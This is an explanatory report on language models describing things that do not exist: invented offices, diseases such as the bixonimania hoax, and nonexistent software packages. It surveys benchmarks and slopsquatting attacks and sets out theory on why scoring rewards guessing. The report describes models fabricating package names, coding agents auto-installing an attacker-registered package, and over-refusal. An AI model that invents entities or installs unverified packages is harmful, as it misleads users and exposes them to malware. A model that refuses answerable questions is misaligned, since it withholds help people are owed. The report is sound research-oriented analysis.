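So a model that doubts the Benefits Reconciliation Office will probably doubt a real office in a small county town as well, and in much the same words. A user can't take those words as evidence that the office doesn't exist. The similarity is useful to researchers because answers about made-up names are easy to grade, whereas checking an answer about an obscure disease takes an expert. But the correlation is between average rates across models and questions, so it doesn't show that a model responds identically to any particular pair of names. Brzezinka also found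 some internal difference between obscure and fabricated names.

The same comparison suggests that some apparent over-refusal is reasonable. The models that abstained most on made-up names also abstained more on real ones, but abstentions about common names were much more often of the fifth type, where the response treats the thing as real but doesn't give the requested detail. Nuclear chemistry, for instance, has no single place of discovery, so a response that points this out isn't refusing an answerable question.

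The fifth type creates the opposite problem with made-up names. A model that replies that entermolecule chemistry "isn't tied to one location" has treated the field as real, yet Jung and Gonen class this reply as abstaining. Some of the low rates for dates and places may therefore conceal cases where the model treated the name as real but had no date or place to give.

An abstention can also contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. In 11, or 17.2% of the 64, at least one claim was false or described something that doesn't exist. Asked about the made-up "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B correctly said that it wasn't a widely known accident. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, which Jung and Gonen marked as hallucinated. The sample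 is too small to establish the true share, but all these answers count as successes in the fabrication rate.

### How reliable the test is

A name missing from Dolma may still belong to something real, because Dolma ends in 2023 and plenty of real things leave little trace in writing. Dolma contained 3,402 of the discarded candidates exactly once, so there are probably others that exist but never appear in it. To estimate how many, Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 2,260 of the made-up names with Google Search, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. A separate check found close variants in Dolma for 156 names (6.9%), though some of the variants meant something different. Removing either group changed the fabrication rates by less than half a percentage point on average, so while mistakes about existence matter for individual names, they hardly affect the comparison between models.

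Silent substitution is harder to deal with. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins, without mentioning the switch. Even an accurate description of the complex counts as fabrication. Jung and Gonen could put an upper bound on the effect of the mildest form, where the model only corrects the spelling and the corrected name appears in Dolma. Counting all of those answers as abstentions would lower the average fabrication rate by only 0.45 points. They had no reliable way to count switches to a different thing. These switches are bad for the user however they are counted, since someone who asked about one procedure and received correct instructions for another would have no reason to suspect it.

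The made-up names vary in quality. "Methods in Intelligent Human" seems to lack a final noun, and "Hama Battle of Fort" reads like a scrambled phrase. The two English speakers who rated a sample gave the made-up entities 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, against 3.6 for rare real ones. Their plausibility ratings were 3.7 and 4.3, respectively. This gap wasn't statistically significant, but with two raters and only 12 real entities, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The raters also barely agreed with each other on plausibility.

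This probably makes the test too easy. Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated somewhat more about names to which a language model assigned a higher probability, and about names that more closely resembled the real ones they came from. The correlations are weak, around 0.2, but they held in all seven models examined. Names from actual incidents, such as "Journal of International Relief", tend to sound more natural than PhantomBench's.

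PhantomBench's categories also differ from the things people ask assistants for help with. They include festivals, elections, accidents and exhibitions, but no agencies, benefits, helplines or official forms. The closest category is legal terms, which the models had trouble with. Models probably wouldn't do much better with government offices, whose names follow formulas at least as rigid as those of festivals. Researchers could test this, since the method works on any list of real names, including a list of field offices.

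### Other tests, and the strongest models

Earlier benchmarks also tested models on things that don't exist. UnknownBench used nonexistent concepts, and HypoTermQA (2024) used hypothetical terms. HalluLens followed in 2025. Jung and Gonen object that most such tests cover few domains or rely on a language model to make up the names, which limits how far the tests can grow. The second objection seems less serious for invented institutions, because a name written by a model may be closer to what an assistant would produce unprompted than one assembled from word counts.

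A newer test is closer to the institutions in this report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions in August 2026, with web search and reasoning switched off. Of these questions, 750 are about fabricated people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works, with 150 in each category.

The results on those 750 questions range from 0.106 to 0.932, a wider spread than on any other part of the test. These aren't fabrication rates, but it is possible to work out limits on the rates from them. When the thing doesn't exist no answer can be correct, so the scoring formula reduces to

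$$\text{score}=0.75\,(1-f)+0.25\,c$$

where $f$ is the fabrication rate and $c$ is 1 minus the average confidence the model stated for its false answers. Since $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the lowest-scoring model must have fabricated at least 86% of the time, and the highest, Claude Sonnet 4, at most about 9%.

Both limits depend on an error-prone rule-based program that sorted the answers. Two people marked 560 answers drawn from the whole test and found that models held back more often than the program had recorded, by an average of 14 percentage points. The program's undercount was smaller for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerates the gap between them, though Claude models still took the top four places overall under the human marks. Şenol and colleagues also included no matching questions about real people or organisations, so these results can't show whether models refuse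 questions they should answer.

In this study, four pairs of older and newer models from the same family qualified, and the newer model scored higher over the whole test in each. GPT-5.4-mini improved most on its predecessor but still came twelfth out of 14. There is no clear trend across generations, because there are so few pairs and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor on PhantomBench. The study also excluded models whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, including two newer Gemini models.

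A company reports its tests of a new model in a system card. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 80.0% for honesty about false premises in April 2026, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that even a very capable model still went along with a fair number of false premises. However, a false premise can concern something real, so the score doesn't show how often the model accepts invented entities.

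Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published five months later, includes no test of false premises or made-up entities in its honesty section. The section does report results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5. It abstained less, so it got more questions right and more wrong. On this test, replacing abstentions with guesses doesn't lower the score if at least half the guesses are correct, but every guess about a made-up name would be wrong.

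OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the ones users had flagged. Some of those errors may well have been invented entities, but the card's hallucination section doesn't separate them from attribute errors and has no test built on made-up names. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Neither company's hallucination section reports how often Mythos 5.1 or Astra fabricates information about nonexistent things, such as how to appeal to an office that doesn't exist.

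## Nonexistent software packages, and what looking a name up can settle

Nobody keeps a complete list of festivals, diseases or public offices, so when a name didn't appear in billions of documents, Jung and Gonen had to take that as a sign that it refers to nothing. Complete lists do exist for software *packages*. Most programs rely on these bundles of code, which other people have written and published. A programmer types a short command containing a package's name to download it from a public *registry*. The main registries are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Each lists every package currently published on it, so researchers can check millions of names automatically.

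### Package names that models volunteer

The first large study of this kind was *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues. They gave programming tasks to three versions of OpenAI's GPT and 13 open models. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For the other half, a language model turned the descriptions of popular packages into requests for code.

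Code doesn't always show which package it needs, so the researchers took names from any install commands the models wrote and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared the names with the packages listed on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

Across 576,000 code samples, the models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% weren't in the registry. Excluding repeats, there were 205,474 nonexistent names. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. These rates are shares of all the names a model wrote, so they aren't comparable with PhantomBench's fabrication rates. The tasks mostly described what the code should do, so the names were largely unprompted.

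Only 0.17% of the false Python names belonged to packages that had existed when the models were trained and had since disappeared, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected many to. Few were misspellings either, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package's name and almost half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python.

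The models often repeated the same false names. The researchers reran 500 tasks that had produced a false name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. Making the models choose tokens less randomly lowered the error rate, but excluding unlikely tokens didn't. Some false names are evidently among a model's most likely outputs, so a programmer who asks again as a check may well get the same one.

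### Why a recurring name is a security risk

Unlike an invented office, an invented package can become real, because anyone can publish one under an unused name. If a model keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and put malicious code behind it. The install command that used to fail then runs the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*, a blend of "slop" (low-quality AI output) and "typosquatting" (registering misspellings of popular names). The danger comes from names that recur, because the attacker has to predict which name a model will give to somebody else.

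Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names these models wrote did not exist, about the same rate as for the GPT models two years earlier. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, no longer far behind the closed models. The tasks had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make these rates too low.

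In the earlier study, 81% of the false names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found 2,282 false names across five models, and 104 of them came from all five. He suggests that tutorials sometimes call a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same mistake from those tutorials. An attacker who registered one of the 104 names could reach users of all five models.

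So far, few people seem to have registered such names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 had become real packages. At least one contained malware, but some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov's list of the names common to all five models had been public by accident for most of that time, so he could test whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, so the rates were nearly identical. However, the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

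The risk grows when an AI agent runs the install command itself, because nobody has to read the name first. *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"; 張, 2026) reports that coding agents kept writing the name "react-codeshift", which combines two real packages, react-codemod and jscodeshift. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name as an experiment, and within weeks 237 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had reportedly downloaded the package automatically.

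It is harder to tell how often criminals do the same. In August 2026 attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) connects the campaign to names that AI invents. But plausible names also fool people, so the names alone don't show that the attackers were counting on language models.

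### When the programmer supplies the name

The false name can also come from the programmer, who may have got it from a colleague or another chatbot. To test this, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar but solvable ones, and gave them to 17 open models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters.

In one request, a programmer on a deadline needed the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite" to load environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. The package did not exist, but DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave a command to install it, along with example code, a set of options and a version for TypeScript. It also gave a security tip never to commit the settings file to the project's shared code.

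Much of this is true of dotenv, a different and popular package that loads environment variables from a file. The options in the answer (the file's path, its encoding and a debugging mode) are real dotenv options. The security tip is also good advice, because such files often contain passwords. If the programmer replaced the false name with "dotenv", the main example would probably work. As written, the command would either fail or install whatever an attacker had published under the false name, giving that code access to the passwords.

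All but one of the 17 models failed on this request. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest failure rate overall, made a similar mistake with another nonexistent package, "@secure-io/sanitize". It attributed the package to Microsoft, which would give a reader a reason not to check.

Across all 270 requests, 54% of the answers contained made-up content and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% handled the request properly in another way, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

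Some of the requests were impossible for theoretical reasons. One asked for a program that counts exactly the different items in a stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Other requests relied on something that sounded plausible but didn't exist, such as a package, a protocol or a language feature. Larger models did much better on the theoretically impossible requests but improved far less on those with plausible inventions. The table gives the percentage of answers with made-up content. Its last column covers only nonexistent npm packages and crates (packages for the programming language Rust).

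| Model size (billions of parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

This is probably because textbooks explain at length why certain problems can't be solved, and a larger model can learn more of these explanations. No such literature exists on dotenv-vault-lite or the Benefits Reconciliation Office.

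The size groups also differ in other ways. Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that can reduce quality, and ran the larger ones without compression. It is fairer to compare two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, which share a training recipe. On the theoretical requests, the smaller version failed 30% of the time and the larger one 26%. On plausible inventions, the smaller version failed 79% of the time and the larger one 80%.

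MiniMax-M3 was the exception, failing on only 31% of the plausible inventions, although it still accepted half of the 22 nonexistent npm packages and crates. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is larger, accepted all 22. MiniMax-M3's long reasoning before it answers may have helped, but on 28 of the 361 requests, including eight solvable ones, it used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered.

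### What makes a request convincing

The models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but when a nonexistent npm package had a correctly spelled name, they treated it as real 94% of the time. A misspelling of "requests", a popular Python package, is close to a name that appears very often in training text, but nothing in "dotenv-vault-lite" looks wrong, since real packages often add a word like "lite" to an existing name. For ten of the 12 nonexistent npm packages, at least 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real, so a programmer who switched to another model would usually have got the same kind of answer.

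The rates varied by language, however. Models accepted 87% of the fictional Rust crates, 63% of the fictional Python packages and 33% of the fictional Java interfaces. Dasu and colleagues wrote only six to 20 requests of each kind, so the exact order may not be reliable.

The wording around the request also affected how often models made things up. Answers contained made-up content 64% of the time when the request was for an example for internal documentation, 43% when it came from someone learning the language, and 44% when it was a "quick question". Requests that mentioned a deadline or instructions from a boss fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dasu and colleagues think models are more compliant when a task sounds like routine work that someone has already approved. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests may account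 for part of the gap, though the order stayed the same after the researchers allowed for the type of request.

This also matters for offices. An employee who asks for a template letter to the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office makes the office sound like an established part of the job. On this evidence, that request would be riskier than a newcomer's question about how to contact the office.

In 19% of the failures, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In another 66%, it gave no warning. Among the three models that failed least, 29% of the failures came with a warning, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. The data fit that account but don't establish it, partly because the automated judge and a human agreed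 on the type of failure only 67% of the time.

PhantomBench would probably have counted many of these answers as abstentions, but the stricter rule makes more sense for packages. A programmer in a hurry can copy the install command without reading the paragraph above it, and an agent may run it immediately.

### What a registry check can settle

An assistant that looked up dotenv-vault-lite on npm before answering would have found nothing. It could then have told the programmer so and suggested dotenv. If a name is missing from the registry, then almost certainly no one can currently install a package from there under that name.

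Even so, a name missing from a public registry isn't always invented. Companies use private packages that no public registry lists. Python code may also refer to a package by something other than its published name, as when it imports PyYAML as "yaml". Churilov had at first counted some correct code of this kind as false and relied on outdated package lists. After he fixed these and similar problems, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python package names from eight models were false. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had also counted modules that come with Python and need no installation.

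Finding the name in the registry proves much less. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files. A model may recommend installing "tabula", which exists on PyPI but formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in 2012. The programmer needed "tabula-py". Strictly, this is an attribute error, but the programmer still ends up with the wrong software, and checking that the name exists would not have caught the mistake.

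Slopsquatting defeats the check in a similar way. If an attacker registers dotenv-vault-lite, the name will pass because the package will exist, as Soundslice's tablature importer did once its developers built it. But here the attacker decides what the package contains. Churilov therefore compared when each package was created with when the model wrote its name. If the package came later, he still counted the name as false.

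Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity, for example. Such a list would keep out an attacker's new package, but someone would have to maintain it, and it would also reject obscure packages that are real. This form of over-refusal would affect the unknown entities that models already handle badly.

Checking package names against a registry misses some inventions. Among the failures on plausible nonexistent things, 18% involved code that would run, because the model had written ordinary code with real packages and attached the fictional name to it. A programmer who asked for a nonexistent security protocol might get a working program whose packages are all in the registry but whose comments claim that it uses the protocol.

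### Giving the model real names first

Software can use *retrieval*, which means looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt before the model answers, instead of checking names afterwards. Spracklen and colleagues built a database of 65,000 short statements about which questions each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could help with. For every task, their system added the five closest matches to the prompt. The share of false names fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for a DeepSeek model.

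The 2026 study of inference-time defenses got a similar result with retrieval, which reduced the share of false Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. That was the lowest share among the seven strategies it compared, and three of the others increased it. Some of the models were very small, with as few as 1.3 billion parameters, so the starting rate is much higher than Churilov found for the leading models of 2026.

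Retrieval probably leaves so many errors because it suggests real names without requiring the model to use them. If none of the five suggestions suits the task, or if a false name is already very likely, the model can still write a false one. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent this by monitoring the model as it writes and stopping it from completing the name of a package that doesn't exist. Any such system needs a list of permitted names, and if the list comes straight from an open registry, an attacker can add a name to it by registering a package.

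Asking the model to check itself worked less well. When Spracklen and colleagues had the models review their own package names and try again if they flagged a false one, DeepSeek's rate fell to 13.0% and CodeLlama's hardly changed, because CodeLlama classified most names as valid. Retraining the models on answers with only real packages cut the rates much further, to 2.7% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for CodeLlama. But the retrained DeepSeek model solved only 25% of a standard set of programming problems, down from 51%.

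Many assistants can now search the web, which should help with some invented names. The tests described so far don't measure how much, because Churilov left out agents that look things up and Şenol and colleagues switched web search off. Search results are weaker evidence that a package exists than a registry entry. Search engines don't cover everything, and they can return pages about things that don't exist. A query for dotenv-vault-lite would also return plenty of pages about packages with similar names.

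### A made-up disease that anyone could look up

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. She and her team wrote two blog posts about it and posted two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed. She told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models.

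By April 2024 chatbots were describing bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, citing reporting by Nature, says that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. Some of these answers came after questions that named the disease, and others after questions that only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström found that chatbots first suggested better-known conditions, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time.

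The two papers were crude forgeries. One of them, *Bixonimania* (2024), says that the researchers recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". Even the abstract should have made a dermatologist suspicious. It gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and refers to skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But the paper also has tables, statistics and a reference list. Three of the references have "bixonimania" in their titles, so a reader who glanced at the list would have thought that other scientists had studied it too.

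Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through training data, which companies collect from the web on a huge scale. Live search seems a more likely explanation for the earliest answers. The preprint server posted this paper on 6 May 2024, after the April answers, so those answers must have relied on the blog posts or the other paper. These had appeared at most a few months earlier, which left very little time for a company to collect the new text, train a model on it and release it. Copilot, however, searched the web through Bing. If live search was the source, it made the false answer possible, because a model relying only on its training data would not have encountered bixonimania.

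A journal article by dermatologists then cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. In March 2026 the medical journal Cureus retracted an article on dark skin around the eyes by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026). The retraction notice mentions "one reference to a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the paper credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) because of its fabricated content, after it had been online for almost two years.

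Because the bixonimania hoax became famous, a search for the name now brings up articles explaining that it is a hoax, and an assistant with web access should get it right. Most invented names never get such articles. Tasmania Tours' page about Weldborough Hot Springs looked like any other travel article until the company deleted it.

What a lookup can settle therefore depends on who can add to the source. Anyone can write a blog post, upload a preprint or register an unused package name, but only the Social Security Administration can add an office to its directory. If the directory doesn't list the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office, an assistant can fairly say that the office isn't one of the agency's field offices, although it would have to look elsewhere to rule out a city or state office.

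## Why training favours a plausible name over an admission of ignorance

Without a directory to consult, an assistant has to answer from what it learned in training. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) gives the example of someone asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. One of its suggestions was the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist, when it could have truthfully said that it didn't know.

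Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, helped develop the best-known statistical explanation of why language models give invented answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that pretraining alone pushes a model to make up certain facts, even if every sentence it learns from is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to questions and abstentions. It also proposed that the habit survives post-training because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know".

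### Writing a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues link the task of writing true statements to the task of judging whether a statement is true. A model that wrote only true sentences about offices in Texas would, in effect, have to reject the false ones. If judging is hard, writing must be hard too, and the researchers express this as an inequality.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. Training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which the proof assumes contains no errors. The model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that it writes something in $\mathcal{E}$.

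Any such model can also act as a judge. Show it a mixture of texts, half from $p$ and half picked at random from $\mathcal{E}$, and count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of texts that it misjudges. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

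The fraction is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes texts from above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two ways the judge can go wrong. If the judge accepts the false sentence "The Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office hears appeals", the model must write that sentence with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the sentence makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the judge's test. Every falsehood the judge accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

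Now suppose the classifier rejects true sentences about a real office in a small town. If the model is calibrated, it generates texts with probabilities below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of these texts are true, and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so true sentences can make up only a small part of this output and the rest must be false.

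A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next, which pushes the calibration error $\delta$ towards zero. If $\delta$ were large, raising or lowering the probability of everything above the threshold would reduce the penalty, so training would tend to make that change.

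A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. One that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong, but it writes those words far more often than people do. One that only repeats its training text also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to true statements it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues describe a database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" for everything else. The result applies to a *base model*, one that has been through pretraining only, so it doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that models can abstain.

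### Counting the facts that appear once

The inequality matters only where judging is hard. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from arbitrary ones, which cannot be derived from a rule. The date a local agency opened is arbitrary, so a model cannot reliably produce it unless it was in the training data.

To estimate how many such facts a model hasn't seen, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all. The share of her sightings that are one-offs estimates the chance that the next bird will be new to her. In the 2025 version, the *singleton rate* is $\mathrm{sr}=|S|/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$ is the set of questions that those examples answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

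$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-r_N,\qquad r_N=\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $r_N$ is a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 statements, each giving the day of the year a local agency opened, and 200 of them are the only mention of that agency's opening day. The singleton rate is 0.2. The usual summary of the theorem is that a base model should then get at least 20% of questions about these opening days wrong.

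At this size, though, the formula guarantees nothing. With 364 wrong answers per question, $2/K$ is only 0.005, but $r_N$ is 2.4, and subtracting it from 0.2 gives a negative number. The simplest bound in the 2023 paper has a smaller correction, $7/\sqrt N$, but at 0.22 it is still larger than 0.2. With 100 million statements and the same 20% share, $r_N$ falls to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. For a very large body of text, the 20% share is therefore a good approximation of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

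The 20% is calculated from $N$, the number of statements rather than the number of agencies. If the text covered 1,000 agencies and mentioned 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each, $N$ would be 8,200 and the singleton rate only 2.4%. The predicted errors are about agencies the model never saw. The 200 agencies mentioned once only indicate how often unseen ones will come up, and the model may remember their dates perfectly.

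The theorem assumes that all the training statements are true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same source as the training text. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, which is a little pessimistic for opening days, since few agencies open on a Sunday. Adding abstentions to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, not whenever it lacks the answer.

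### From missing dates to invented offices

Applying the singleton theorem to names that users supply is an inference, because the theorem concerns questions about arbitrary facts that have a right answer. "On what day did the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office open?" has no right answer because the office doesn't exist, and if the question never appears in the training text, it has no weight in $\mathrm{err}$. A model could describe a thousand nonexistent offices to users who named them without changing its error rate in the theorem.

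Kalai and Vempala mention made-up names only as a separate cause of error. In their example, a prompt begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", and the only true way to continue is to retract it. A model is unlikely to write "actually never mind, I have no idea", because people seldom publish sentences that end that way. PhantomBench does give the inference some support, since models that answered questions about rare real things also tended to answer questions about made-up ones.

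Volunteered names fit the theory better, since the general inequality covers any falsehood a model writes. Whether an office with a formulaic name exists is also close to an arbitrary fact. When Jung and Gonen shuffled the parts of real names, 28% of the results were already in use, and it would be hard to pick those out from the wording alone. A calibrated model that produces names of this kind should therefore invent many. Estimating how many would require measuring $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for agency names.

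The theory has more trouble explaining invented publications. Kalai and Vempala point out that a book or article usually appears many times, on its author's website, in indexes and in other people's references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, which leaves no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, but models still do. The same reasoning applies to federal appeals court decisions, which later cases cite, but a model invented the one cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. The later papers attribute such errors to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain some of the best-known invented entities.

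The theory also defines truth unusually. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a "fact" in the 2023 framework is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Once those documents include papers about bixonimania, a model that describes the disease isn't hallucinating by this definition, but a correct statement about an office that no document mentions would count as a hallucination.

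### Experiments with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2026) ran simulations in which changing the share of facts that appear only once in the training data changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026).

In November 2026, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested another consequence of the same idea, that a model which gives probability to statements it hasn't seen will sometimes be right. They trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and varied the share of examples the models saw only once. The correct answers in the test sets dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more once-seen examples found more of these answers. Repeating the training data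 made the models less calibrated and weakened the link, as the theory predicts.

These experiments measured discoveries, not made-up names, so they support the mechanism rather than its application to offices. Their theory does apply to offices, however. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that some unseen statements are fairly likely to be true, whereas Kalai and Vempala had assumed that all are equally likely, which leaves almost no chance of discovering anything. If a model's guesses among the likelier statements are true with probability $\gamma$, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every falsehood. If $\gamma$ were 28%, the rate that Jung and Gonen's shuffling happened to achieve, a model would write about two names that are in use for every five that aren't.

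### Why a guess never loses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance whenever it would otherwise make something up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

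Suppose a user asks which local agency hears appeals about overpayments, and the model can offer a name that is 20% likely to be right. Under this scoring, giving the name earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the name has any chance of being right, and ties with abstaining when it has none.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer is right. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score for answering is

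$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2). At a confidence of 0.2, answering is worth $0.2-0.8\times 3=-2.2$ points, so the model should abstain. For an office that doesn't exist, no description can be right, so each one costs the full 3 points.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair one with hallucinations may get 5 or 6. Benchmarks have changed a little since that review in June 2025. AA-Omniscience, for instance, penalises wrong answers.

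Changing the scoring rule can reverse how two models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A model that always abstained would score zero, higher than both.

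Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a question will be scored, which they call an open rubric. To see what difference this makes, they applied a simple check to four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows mean scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy with check | Score with a stated 1-point penalty | Same, with check |
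|---|---|---|---|---|
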